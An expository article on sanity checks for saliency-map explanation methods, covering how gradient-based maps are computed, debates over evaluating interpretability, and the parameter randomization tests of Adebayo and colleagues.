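# Sanity checks for explanations of machine learning models

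## Saliency maps and the difficulty of judging them

A sanity check for an explanation method is a basic test of whether its explanations have anything to do with the machine learning model. A program that sorts photographs or writes text contains millions or billions of numbers set by a training procedure rather than a person, and nobody can tell from reading them why the program gave a particular answer. Researchers have therefore written explanation methods, which take a trained model, usually together with an input, and return an account of what the model did. Many of these methods produce a saliency map, or attribution map, which gives each part of an input, such as each pixel of a photograph, a score for its importance to the output. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap over the photograph, which can look convincing even if it reveals little about the model.

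### From a photograph to a score

Most of the early work on saliency maps concerned image classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and returns one score for each class. If "husky" gets the highest score, the classifier labels the photograph a husky. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Explanation methods usually deal with one class at a time, so S(x) will denote the score of a single class.

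A neural network computes S(x) in layers. Its designers choose the architecture, meaning the number and kind of layers and the connections between them. Each layer multiplies its inputs by parameters, or weights. Between these multiplications, rectified linear units, or ReLUs, leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Training runs the network on labelled examples and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights can compute quite different functions.

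The methods below are all applied after training, when the model's weights are fixed. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, call this post-hoc explanation and contrast it with using models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define an explanation as a function E(x) that takes the same d numbers as the classifier and returns a score for each. Their notation omits the network, though E should depend on it as well as on x.

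### Eight ways to compute a map

The gradient lists, for each input number, how fast the score changes when that number changes slightly:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justified using the gradient by comparison with linear models, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs and the size of each weight shows how much the matching pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but close to any one image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the gradient. Their maps show the absolute value of each gradient entry, and for a colour image they use the largest of the three absolute values at each pixel.

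Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the input number it belongs to (the sign ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication):

E(x) = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

A model with two inputs shows how the gradient differs from gradient times input. Let f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂. The output rises by twice any small increase in x₁ and falls by the amount of any small increase in x₂, so the gradient is (2, −1) at every input. At the input x = (4, 1), the output is 7, and gradient times input is (4 × 2, 1 × −1) = (8, −1), which sums to the output. x₁ matters twice as much as x₂ when judged by the gradient, and eight times as much when judged by the product. Neither figure is wrong, because the gradient describes how a further small change in each input would affect the output, while the product divides the model's current output between the inputs.

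Both maps can go wrong where a function flattens out. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, although x is the only thing that could have raised the output. Their own method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input x′, which stands for "nothing present" (a black image, say), to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance between the two:

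Eᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the flat example with x′ = 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average is 1/2, so x gets a score of 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. The scores also depend on the reference input. For the linear model at (4, 1), the reference (0, 0) gives (8, −1) again, but the reference (1, 1) gives (6, 0), because x₂ equals its reference value.

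Guided backpropagation alters the way software computes a gradient. Ordinary backpropagation starts at the score and works back towards the input, carrying a signal R, the rate at which the score changes with each unit. At a ReLU the signal survives if the number z that entered the unit on the forward pass was positive, and becomes zero otherwise. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a further condition, that the signal itself must be positive:

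R(below) = R(above) if z > 0 and R(above) > 0, otherwise 0

If ordinary backpropagation would pass a gradient of −3 back through an active unit, guided backpropagation passes 0 instead. Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is no longer a true gradient. Wang and colleagues consider the method's inability to identify evidence against a class a clear drawback.

Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. Image networks commonly contain convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture; each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer, weight each one by the average gradient of the score over its grid, add them together and set negative totals to zero:

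E(x) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Z is the number of positions in the grid. In two of the networks they used the grid measured 14 by 14, so software has to enlarge it to cover the photograph, and the map shows a soft patch with no fine detail. Guided Grad-CAM restores the detail by multiplying the enlarged patch, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map:

E(x) = E(Grad-CAM) ⊙ E(guided backpropagation)

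SmoothGrad, from Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, can wrap around any of these methods. It makes N copies of the input, adds random noise gₙ to each, and averages the N maps:

E(smooth)(x) = (1/N) Σₙ E(x + gₙ)

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) begins with the score itself and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, so that every layer's shares add up to the same total. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the basic rule:

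Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ, where zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ

The method distributes a unit's relevance Rⱼ among the units below it in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ. Each contribution is the lower unit's value times the weight on the connection. One common variant adds a small constant to the denominator, which is the sum of these contributions, to keep the division stable.

For the linear model at (4, 1), the contributions are 8 and −1 and the relevance to share out is 7, so LRP gives (8, −1), the same as gradient times input. In ReLU networks without bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its sums), the small-constant variant always reduces to gradient times input, a result that Sarpong and Commey credit to Ancona and colleagues. SmoothGrad applied to the gradient leaves (2, −1) unchanged, since the gradient of a linear function is the same at every noisy copy of the input. Guided backpropagation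 relies on ReLUs and Grad-CAM on a convolutional layer, and this model has neither.

### No correct map to compare with

That makes three different maps for a model simple enough to understand at a glance. A classifier is easier to test because each photograph in the test set has a label, so an engineer can count the errors, but saliency maps have no such labels. Wang and colleagues describe the problem in terms of equations, where a method must find d unknown scores from a single prediction and infinitely many answers fit without extra constraints.

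Some of the disagreement arises because people want to know different things. Sarpong and Commey consider the function f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each input 1/2 when the reference is (0, 0), but gives all the credit to x₂ when the reference is (1, 0). They argue that both results are right relative to their references. Agreeing on the reference does not always resolve the disagreement, however. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), as the inputs move in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients credits x₁ with the entire output because x₁ is the smaller input all along the line. A rival method from economics switches the inputs on one at a time, averages over the possible orders, and gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

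When a saliency map for a real network looks odd, it is also hard to tell whether the map or the network is at fault. Suppose that a map for a photograph of a boat highlights the water. The classifier may rely on the water, in which case the map is accurate and the classifier is flawed, or it may rely on the boat, in which case the map is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could not distinguish these cases with any empirical evaluation they could think of. One can blot out the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the class score falls, but the blotted photograph is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. One can also measure how much of the map lies inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. This assumes that the network uses only the object, but in one of their examples the map for a cabbage butterfly also marked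 pixels on the leaf, which might be useful evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues turned instead to axioms, which are properties such as completeness that can be proved from a method's formula without looking at any map.

In practice, researchers judged saliency maps by how they looked. Springenberg and colleagues recommended guided backpropagation over its predecessor because it produced "cleaner" and "sharper" pictures, and Smilkov and colleagues reported that averaging improved the "visual coherence" of maps from other methods. These qualities are reasonable to want in a picture, but they are weak evidence about a network. A speckled map might accurately show that a network depends on scattered pixels, in which case cleaning it up would make it less accurate. A sharp map may not reflect the network either, since Adebayo and colleagues found that an edge detector, which does not use the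 model at all, produces images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Selvaraju and colleagues used paid raters for part of their evaluation, which is more systematic but still measures how people respond to the pictures.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the force of a test

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Sarpong and Commey cite Jacovi and Goldberg for this distinction and for the complaint that work on language models often conflates the two.

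Wang and colleagues describe a classifier that mistakes a husky for a wolf because there is snow in the background. A saliency map that highlights the dog looks sensible but is unfaithful, since the classifier relied on the snow. An engineer needs the map that highlights the snow, even though it looks like a failure. Had the classifier relied on the dog, a faithful map and a merely plausible one would have looked much the same. A map's plausibility is therefore informative only to someone who already knows that the classifier uses the right part of the picture, which is what the map was meant to establish.

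Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Selvaraju and colleagues remark that a fully faithful explanation might be the complete description of the model, and nobody could take in such a description of a deep network. Any map a person can use leaves something out. A single test is unlikely to certify a map as faithful, but it can check a condition that a faithful map would have to meet.

Such a condition is necessary because a map that breaks it cannot be right. It is sufficient only if every map that meets it is right, and the conditions in this field are hardly ever sufficient. Completeness, which Sundararajan and colleagues describe as "a sanity check", is an example of a condition that is not sufficient. For the linear model at (4, 1) with the reference (0, 0), the entries of a complete map must add up to 7. The map (5, 5) fails. The map (8, −1) passes, but so do (7, 0), which gives x₂ no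 part in the output, and (0, 7), which credits the whole output to x₂ even though x₂ lowered it. Wang and colleagues make the same point about the axioms in general, and Sarpong and Commey make it about the tests of Adebayo and colleagues.

Failing a test is stronger evidence than passing one, but what a failure shows also depends on the map's purpose. The gradient (2, −1) fails the completeness test because its entries add up to 1, yet it describes exactly how a small change to either input would affect the output. Completeness is necessary for a map meant to divide up an output, but not for a map of sensitivities. A failed sanity check therefore rules a method out for a particular use, which whoever runs the check has to specify. Adebayo and colleagues reject a method when its behaviour conflicts with the needs of the task. For an engineer looking for a fault in a network's weights, that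 excludes any map that would stay the same whatever the weights were.

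## What Doshi-Velez and Kim asked of interpretability research

A year before Adebayo and colleagues published their tests, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argued that researchers should say what an explanation is for and measure whether it serves that purpose. It is a position paper with no experiments, which they reworked as a book chapter in 2018. It covers both models simple enough to read directly and methods for explaining models that are not. They found more than 20,000 publications on interpretability from the previous five years, but little agreement on what it was or how to measure it.

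Researchers usually supported a claim of interpretability in one of two ways. Some showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that people must be able to interpret it. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as lists of rules or linear models with few nonzero weights, and then looked for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought that both approaches relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They found this partly reasonable, since an explanation meant for people should at least look reasonable to people. But researchers can't tell from an impression alone whether a list of 200 rules is as interpretable as a list of five, whether a model that uses few features is easier to understand than one that compares each case with a few typical examples, or whether a doctor and a loan officer need the same kind of explanation.

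Doshi-Velez and Kim adapt a dictionary definition and define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". Because the definition includes a person, a fact about the model alone, such as its small size, cannot establish that the model is interpretable. The definition does not mention faithfulness, though perhaps the word "explain" implies it.

### Problems that nobody has fully specified

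Doshi-Velez and Kim think only some systems need explanations. They argue that the need arises from incompleteness, when the formal problem a system solves leaves out something people want from it. Few people want an explanation from a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because its mistakes do little harm or because engineers have studied the problem well enough to trust the machine.

Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. Sensors may locate a missile only to within some distance, but an engineer can calculate that margin and plan around it. The engineer cannot do the same for a requirement that nobody wrote down. A bank may want a fair loan classifier but be unable to define fairness completely, and even if it explicitly protects some groups, it may overlook a bias it never considered. Engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system might be unsafe. A clinical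 system may optimise cholesterol control and ignore whether patients will keep to the treatment. Scientists want knowledge from a model but cannot completely state what would count as knowledge. Even when two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, each have a precise definition, nobody may know exactly how they trade off.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) had already traced the demand for interpretability to a similar mismatch between what training optimises and what matters in use. Lipton gives the example of a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The pattern in the records was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept their risk low. Testing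 the model's accuracy on similar records would not have exposed the problem. A faithful explanation might have, by showing that asthma lowered the predicted risk. An unfaithful one could have left asthma out and listed only sensible reasons, giving doctors no cause for alarm.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to an explanation's actual use.

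| Level | Who takes part | Task | Cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts in the field | The real task, or a shorter version of it | High: experts' time and careful design | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | Lower, with a larger pool of participants | Participants predict a model's output from an explanation |
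| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | Calculating a proxy for interpretability | Low: no recruitment or ethics approval | Researchers show that a model uses fewer features than its rivals |

An application-grounded test gives strong evidence because it measures whether the system achieves its purpose. For example, researchers can judge a program that gives homework hints by students' scores on a later test. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing a system's explanations with ones written by people, since hints that improve scores might still be worse than a teacher's. Human-grounded tests don't use the real setting, which gives researchers more control. For example, a researcher can study which explanations people grasp under severe time pressure by inventing an abstract task and holding its difficulty constant.

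Functionally-grounded evaluation depends on the other levels. Counting a model's nonzero weights is easy, but the count indicates how interpretable the model is only if experiments with people have shown that models with fewer nonzero weights are easier to understand. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend such proxies mainly for kinds of model that human experiments have already validated. They also allow proxies when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

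They wanted the results of separate studies to add up as well. Imagine a matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well the method worked on the task. One cell might record how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia in American patients under 30. With enough cells filled, matrix factorization could estimate the others. In its simplest form it gives each task i a short list of numbers uᵢ and each method j a list vⱼ of the same length, chosen so that the known cells satisfy

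Mᵢⱼ ≈ uᵢ · vⱼ

Here Mᵢⱼ is the measured performance, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Recommendation systems use the same technique with other customers' ratings to predict how much a customer will like a film.

The numbers in uᵢ might correspond to real features of the tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim guess that preventing a medical error at the bedside and moderating posts on social media have similar needs, because both involve a quick decision about a single case. A scientist looking for general patterns in a large dataset may have days to study an explanation. The user's expertise and the part of the problem that is incomplete could also matter. For methods, they suggest looking at the units of an explanation (pixels, diagnoses, example cases), how many there are and how they combine. They admit that filling the matrix would be expensive because every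 cell requires an experiment in a real application, so they propose testing their guesses first with simpler human-grounded studies.

### Liking an explanation and predicting a model

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks for such studies. In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and describe a change to the input that would change the output.

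A classifier mistook a husky for a wolf because of the snow in the picture. In a forced choice between a map highlighting the dog and one highlighting the snow, many people would probably choose the dog. In forward simulation, a participant shown another husky in the snow should predict that the classifier will answer "wolf", which is hard to do without having learned about the snow. In counterfactual simulation, the participant should suggest removing the snow to change the classifier's answer.

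Forced choice can therefore favor an explanation that has nothing to do with the model, such as an edge detector's neat outline of the dog. Forward simulation is harder to pass this way, because an edge map contains nothing about the classifier that isn't already in the photograph. The map might still help people a little by drawing their attention to the animal. If the classifier is usually right, people may also score well just by naming what they see. A fair test needs to compare people's predictions with and without explanations, and to include enough inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

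Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, took both precautions and noticed a further flaw in forward simulation as first proposed: some explanations give away the answer. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour around one input, displays a predicted probability, so a participant only has to read it. Hase and Bansal therefore showed people explanations for one set of inputs and tested them on another. They also required a prediction for every input, so that a method could not score well by covering only a few easy cases. For counterfactual simulation, they asked people to predict the output for an edited input, which is easier to run at scale than asking people to invent the edit.

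Thirty-two undergraduates made more than 2,100 predictions about classifiers of film reviews and of personal income, before and after seeing explanations from one of five methods. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 percentage points, from an average of 71%. A method that compares each input with a similar stored case raised accuracy on the counterfactual questions by about 10 points, from an average of 63%. No other gain was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal group the same answers once by dataset and again by type of test, which gives 20 comparisons, so one or two significant results could be luck. The margins of error were mostly around ten points, so the study could also have missed modest benefits. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped with counterfactual questions. Explanations that combined several methods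 were among the best rated but did not clearly help.

More recent evidence also suggests that people's ratings don't always reveal when an explanation lacks content. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to claim Social Security, the state pension. During practice, a third received informative explanations, such as that a person with a long lifespan should wait for larger monthly payments. Another third received empty, or "placebic", explanations, which sounded like reasons but added nothing, such as that claiming at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The rest received none. In a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years after informative explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. Only the difference between the informative and empty explanations was significant.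 Yet those two groups were equally satisfied with the program that had explained the answers. The same researchers had run a similar experiment with chess puzzles in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), where one of the empty explanations was "This move is the most advantageous".

Shymanski and colleagues wrote all the explanations themselves, and even the empty ones were true, so their experiment does not show how people would rate an explanation that was false or unrelated to the model. Those explanations are also a concern, because designers can tailor explanations to what users like. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) calls a tailored explanation persuasive if it sacrifices some accuracy to be more convincing, and calls an explanation descriptive if it matches the model as closely as its format allows. A test that measures users'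 trust may well favour persuasive explanations.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because it measures plausibility. They also reject tests that measure how well people perform a task with the help of an explanation. This objection applies less to forward simulation, because participants have to predict the model's output even when that output is wrong. But a low score may only mean that an accurate explanation was too hard to read. Testing whether an explanation depends on the model is a separate matter and requires no participants.

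Doshi-Velez and Kim do not propose randomization tests, which compare explanations of a trained model with explanations of a model that has random weights or learned from shuffled labels. Such tests would come closest to their functionally-grounded level, but the proxies they discuss there, such as sparsity, concern how easily people can understand a model. Kim later co-wrote the 2018 paper that introduced the randomization tests.

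### Matching claims to evidence

The paper's most general rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. Researchers who say a method helps doctors should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task. If they claim only to have found a more accurate model with at most ten features, they can show this by calculation. By the same rule, a claim that a saliency map shows what a network used requires evidence about the network.

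Lipton traces the difficulty to the word "interpretability" itself, which covers several different ideas. A model may be transparent, which can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training procedure is well understood. Or a model may be opaque and come with explanations produced afterwards, such as saliency maps. These properties can conflict. A linear model with thousands of elaborately engineered inputs can be harder to work through than a compact neural network, though people often call linear models more interpretable. Lipton therefore asks authors to choose a definition before claiming interpretability and, for explanations produced afterwards, to state an objective and show that the explanations meet it. On this view, a single score for interpretability would mix several properties.

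Lipton also warns against designing explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands, because designers may, even unintentionally, optimise for explanations that are plausible but misleading. He compares this to college admissions, where officials have attributed decisions to qualities such as "leadership" that often disguised racial or gender discrimination. A developer who keeps adjusting an explanation method until it wins forced-choice comparisons could also end up with plausible but misleading explanations.

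In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, written after the randomization tests, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) focused more on scientific practice than on definitions. They objected that researchers often build an intuition from striking pictures without stating what result would prove it wrong. Their example is neurons (the individual units of a network) that respond strongly to one feature, such as curves. The claim that such neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function cannot be tested, because nobody has said what would count against it. The prediction that such neurons exist could be proved wrong, but finding some would not show that the network needs them. A more informative prediction is that switching them off will lower the network's accuracy.

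In their strongest version, switching off curve neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. They also name a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves through patterns spread across many neurons. If so, removing such a pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons. Leavitt and Morcos cite a real case, a neuron that Radford and colleagues found to track whether a text was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest later switched it off, the network's ability to detect sentiment barely changed.

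For saliency maps, a falsifiable claim might be that the maps change when the network does, or that people who see them predict the network's behaviour better. Leavitt and Morcos want tests of both kinds and call them "two sides of the same coin". They cite Chandrasekaran and colleagues, who found that saliency maps did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about pictures, and Alqaraawi and colleagues, who found only a weak benefit for image classifiers. They suggest that the maps may look meaningful but have no relation to the models. Testing that explanation requires a control on the model, because an experiment with people can show that the maps do not help but not why.

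*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard to newer work that intervenes on a network's internal parts. It rates this work as more falsifiable than much of the earlier work but still short of the ideal, which requires stable parts, predictable effects when researchers change them, and clear criteria for failure.

### How much testing has followed

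The best-known figure for how many explainable AI papers test their methods with people comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 253 had phrases such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in their titles or abstracts. They read those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation method with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

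The figure is probably too low, because the search terms did not include the common phrase "user study" and nobody read the other 18,001 papers. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. Another review, which used a different search, gives some idea of the undercount. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) screened titles and abstracts from every field and kept 1,346 papers that seemed to report user studies. Of the 274 about healthcare, 84 had no user study, and only 82 met all the review's criteria. If the proportion is similar in other fields, several hundred papers would qualify, a few times as many as Suh and colleagues found but still a small part of the literature.

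Papers from leading conferences do better. Nauta and colleagues' *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed papers from 2014 to 2020 and found that 58% included a quantitative evaluation, while 33% offered only anecdotal evidence. Suh and colleagues report that about one in five tested with users.

In the 2025 count, 109 of the 237 papers whose titles or abstracts suggested testing with people (46%) had not tested their method with anyone. Some of the other 128 ran weak tests. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many used college students in place of the pilots or doctors who would use the system. Some just asked participants whether a method was explainable, or had them choose between it and an obviously worse alternative. Doshi-Velez and Kim had listed forced choice as a basic test, but almost any fluent explanation would pass it in this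 form.

Researchers have also begun to use language models in place of human participants. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, write explanations of a program's forecasts of household electricity use and then act as the readers. In one task, the readers estimated how far off each forecast was. They chose the right range 42% of the time from the figures alone and 39% with a written explanation added, a difference that was not significant. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the readers' confidence, and a control with empty text indicated that the mere presence of text caused the increase. The result resembles what Shymanski and colleagues found with people. But under the 2017 scheme, an experiment without people is functionally grounded, and language models can validly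 stand in for human readers only if someone has shown that the two respond alike.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes checking whether an explanation is faithful to the model as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly and have to rely on indirect tests. Those tests are based on different assumptions, and their results can change with the task and the model.

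## The two randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues

An edge detector is a program that marks where brightness changes sharply in a picture. It needs no training, and its output depends only on the picture. Adebayo and colleagues ran one on photographs of a junco (a small bird), some corn and a wheaten terrier, and compared the results with saliency maps for Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced the maps most like the edge detector's output. When Adebayo and colleagues erased everything except the edges from a photograph, these two methods produced much the same maps as before.

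The edge detector's picture of the junco marks the outline of the bird, which is roughly what a person would expect a network to use. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here, because a viewer who already believes the network relied on the bird will take the outline as evidence that it did.

A saliency map can resemble the output of an edge detector without being wrong. One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers was not surprised by the similarity, because neural networks process edges and shapes. If a network recognised birds by their outlines, a faithful map would have to look like an outline. The stronger objection to using an edge detector as an explanation is that it would give the same picture for any network, including one with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues tested which saliency methods share this defect.

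### Rejecting a method for its invariances

An invariance is a change to the model, the data or the input that leaves an explanation the same. Every explanation method has some, and many are harmless. If an engineer adds 5 to a class score for every input, the gradient stays the same, as it should, because the score still responds to each pixel as before. An edge detector doesn't use the model at all, so it is invariant to every change in the model.

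Adebayo and colleagues reject a method for any task whose requirements conflict with one of its invariances, so that invariance makes the method unsuitable for an engineer looking for damaged weights. In *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo (2022) treats such damage as a bug that could happen in practice, when someone accidentally resets a trained model's weights before using the model.

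This argument avoids the main obstacle to testing saliency maps, the lack of a correct map to compare them with. It requires only two networks that differ in a way that matters for the task and a way to measure whether their maps also differ. People can still disagree about which differences a map should show.

The comparison is modelled on randomization tests in statistics. A medical researcher might shuffle the labels "drug" and "placebo" among patients many times to see how large a difference chance alone produces. Adebayo and colleagues likewise compare a real network with a randomized one, but they report how similar the two networks' maps are and do not calculate probabilities.

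### Replacing the weights

The parameter randomization test compares maps from a trained network with maps from a network of the same architecture that has random weights. In its cascading form, it works down from the output:

1. Compute the map for an input from the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers.
3. Compute the map for the same input again and measure how similar it is to the original.
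4. Replace the weights of the next layer down as well, keep the layers above it random, and repeat the measurement.
5. Continue until no learned weights remain, then average the results over many inputs.

The other form randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in all the others, which isolates the effect of each layer. In the cascading form, by the time a lower layer is randomized, all the layers above it are already random, so a small further change in the map is weak evidence of how much that layer mattered.

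Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3 in 17 steps. They began with the layer that produces the class scores, continued through eleven blocks that each contain filters of several sizes, and ended with five single convolutional layers. At each step they randomized the filter weights, the biases and the variables that rescale the network's signals. The first step already makes the class scores meaningless, so a map intended for debugging should change at that step.

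They also trained two much smaller networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on Fashion MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. One, a convolutional network with two convolutional layers, classified 99.2% of the MNIST test images correctly. The other, a multi-layer perceptron, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, classified 98.7% correctly. They drew the random weights from a normal distribution with its extreme values cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

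### Four measures of similarity

Before comparing two maps, Adebayo and colleagues scale each one to the range from −1 to 1. Two of their four similarity measures are versions of Spearman rank correlation, which puts the pixels in order of their scores and compares the two orders. If n is the number of pixels, dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's positions in the two orders, and no scores are tied, then

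ρ = 1 − 6 Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation of 1 means that the two maps order the pixels identically, 0 means that the orders are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. One version ranks pixels by their signed scores, so pixels that count strongly against the class come last. The other ranks them by the absolute values of their scores, so the same pixels come near the top. If every score in a map changes sign, the version with absolute values gives 1 and the signed version gives −1.

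The structural similarity index (SSIM) slides a small window over both maps and compares the brightness, contrast and pattern inside it. The fourth measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), where "gradient" means a change in brightness across the picture, not the gradient of a class score. It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, records the directions of change within each cell, and correlates the records of the two maps. Adebayo and colleagues applied SSIM and HOG only to the ImageNet maps, because these measures suit natural photographs better than digits on a plain background.

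As a baseline, they compared maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero for each of the three methods they tried. Noise is a low baseline, however, because two maps of the same photograph may both follow its outlines, and so score well above zero, even if they come from unrelated networks. Adebayo's 2022 thesis gives a rule of thumb for SSIM: values from 0.2 to 0.4 indicate weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The 2018 paper sets no threshold for any measure. Adebayo and colleagues judged each method by its curves and, despite their warnings about visual inspection, by how its maps looked.

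### Maps that changed and maps that did not

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass. One reviewer of their paper said that maps from both methods changed drastically once the top layer was random and stayed noisy from then on, which is appropriate for a network that has lost what it learned.

The numbers support the gradient better than they support Grad-CAM. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM curve is at the top of the chart, next to the curves of the two methods that fail, possibly because Grad-CAM draws soft, enlarged patches. Most small windows in such a map are smooth, and smooth windows look much alike even when the patches have moved. Sarpong and Commey, who tabulate published results of the randomization tests, list the Grad-CAM family as a partial pass because its variants behave differently.

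Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. In the version presented at the conference, Adebayo and colleagues reported that these maps did not change on any network or dataset, however much of the network was random. They added a medical example with Inception v4, a related network they had trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray. The guided backpropagation map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map from one with completely random weights.

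Adebayo and colleagues later reported, in a correction published with their code, that randomizing the higher layers does not change the guided backpropagation map, but randomizing the lower layers does distort it. Even with every layer random, they still found the map visually very similar to the input photograph, and they consider the paper's findings otherwise unchanged. The correction presumably affects the X-ray example, since the random network there had no learned weights. It matters less to an engineer, because a network with random upper layers is already useless as a classifier and the guided backpropagation map does not reveal this. Nie and colleagues had explained part of this result mathematically by showing that the method partly reconstructs its input.

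Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, so one would expect it to share some of guided backpropagation's insensitivity. But the multiplication should also remove everything outside the region Grad-CAM highlights. A reviewer of the submitted version noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the guided backpropagation maps beside them, even in a corner where Grad-CAM gave a score of zero. If a software error caused this, the result for Guided Grad-CAM is less reliable than the result for guided backpropagation.

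Integrated gradients and gradient times input are harder to classify. The shape of the junco remains visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 are randomized. Spearman correlation with absolute values, SSIM and HOG also indicate that these maps resemble the originals. But the signed Spearman correlation falls to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomized. The pixels with large scores are still mostly on the bird, but many that counted in favour of the class now count against it.

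For example, suppose that randomization replaces the weights of the linear model f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ with −0.5 and 1, and that the input is (4, 1). The gradient changes from (2, −1) to (−0.5, 1). Its larger absolute value moves from x₁ to x₂, so the randomization is easy to detect. Gradient times input changes from (8, −1) to (−2, 1). Both signs flip, but x₁ still has the larger absolute score because its input value is 4.

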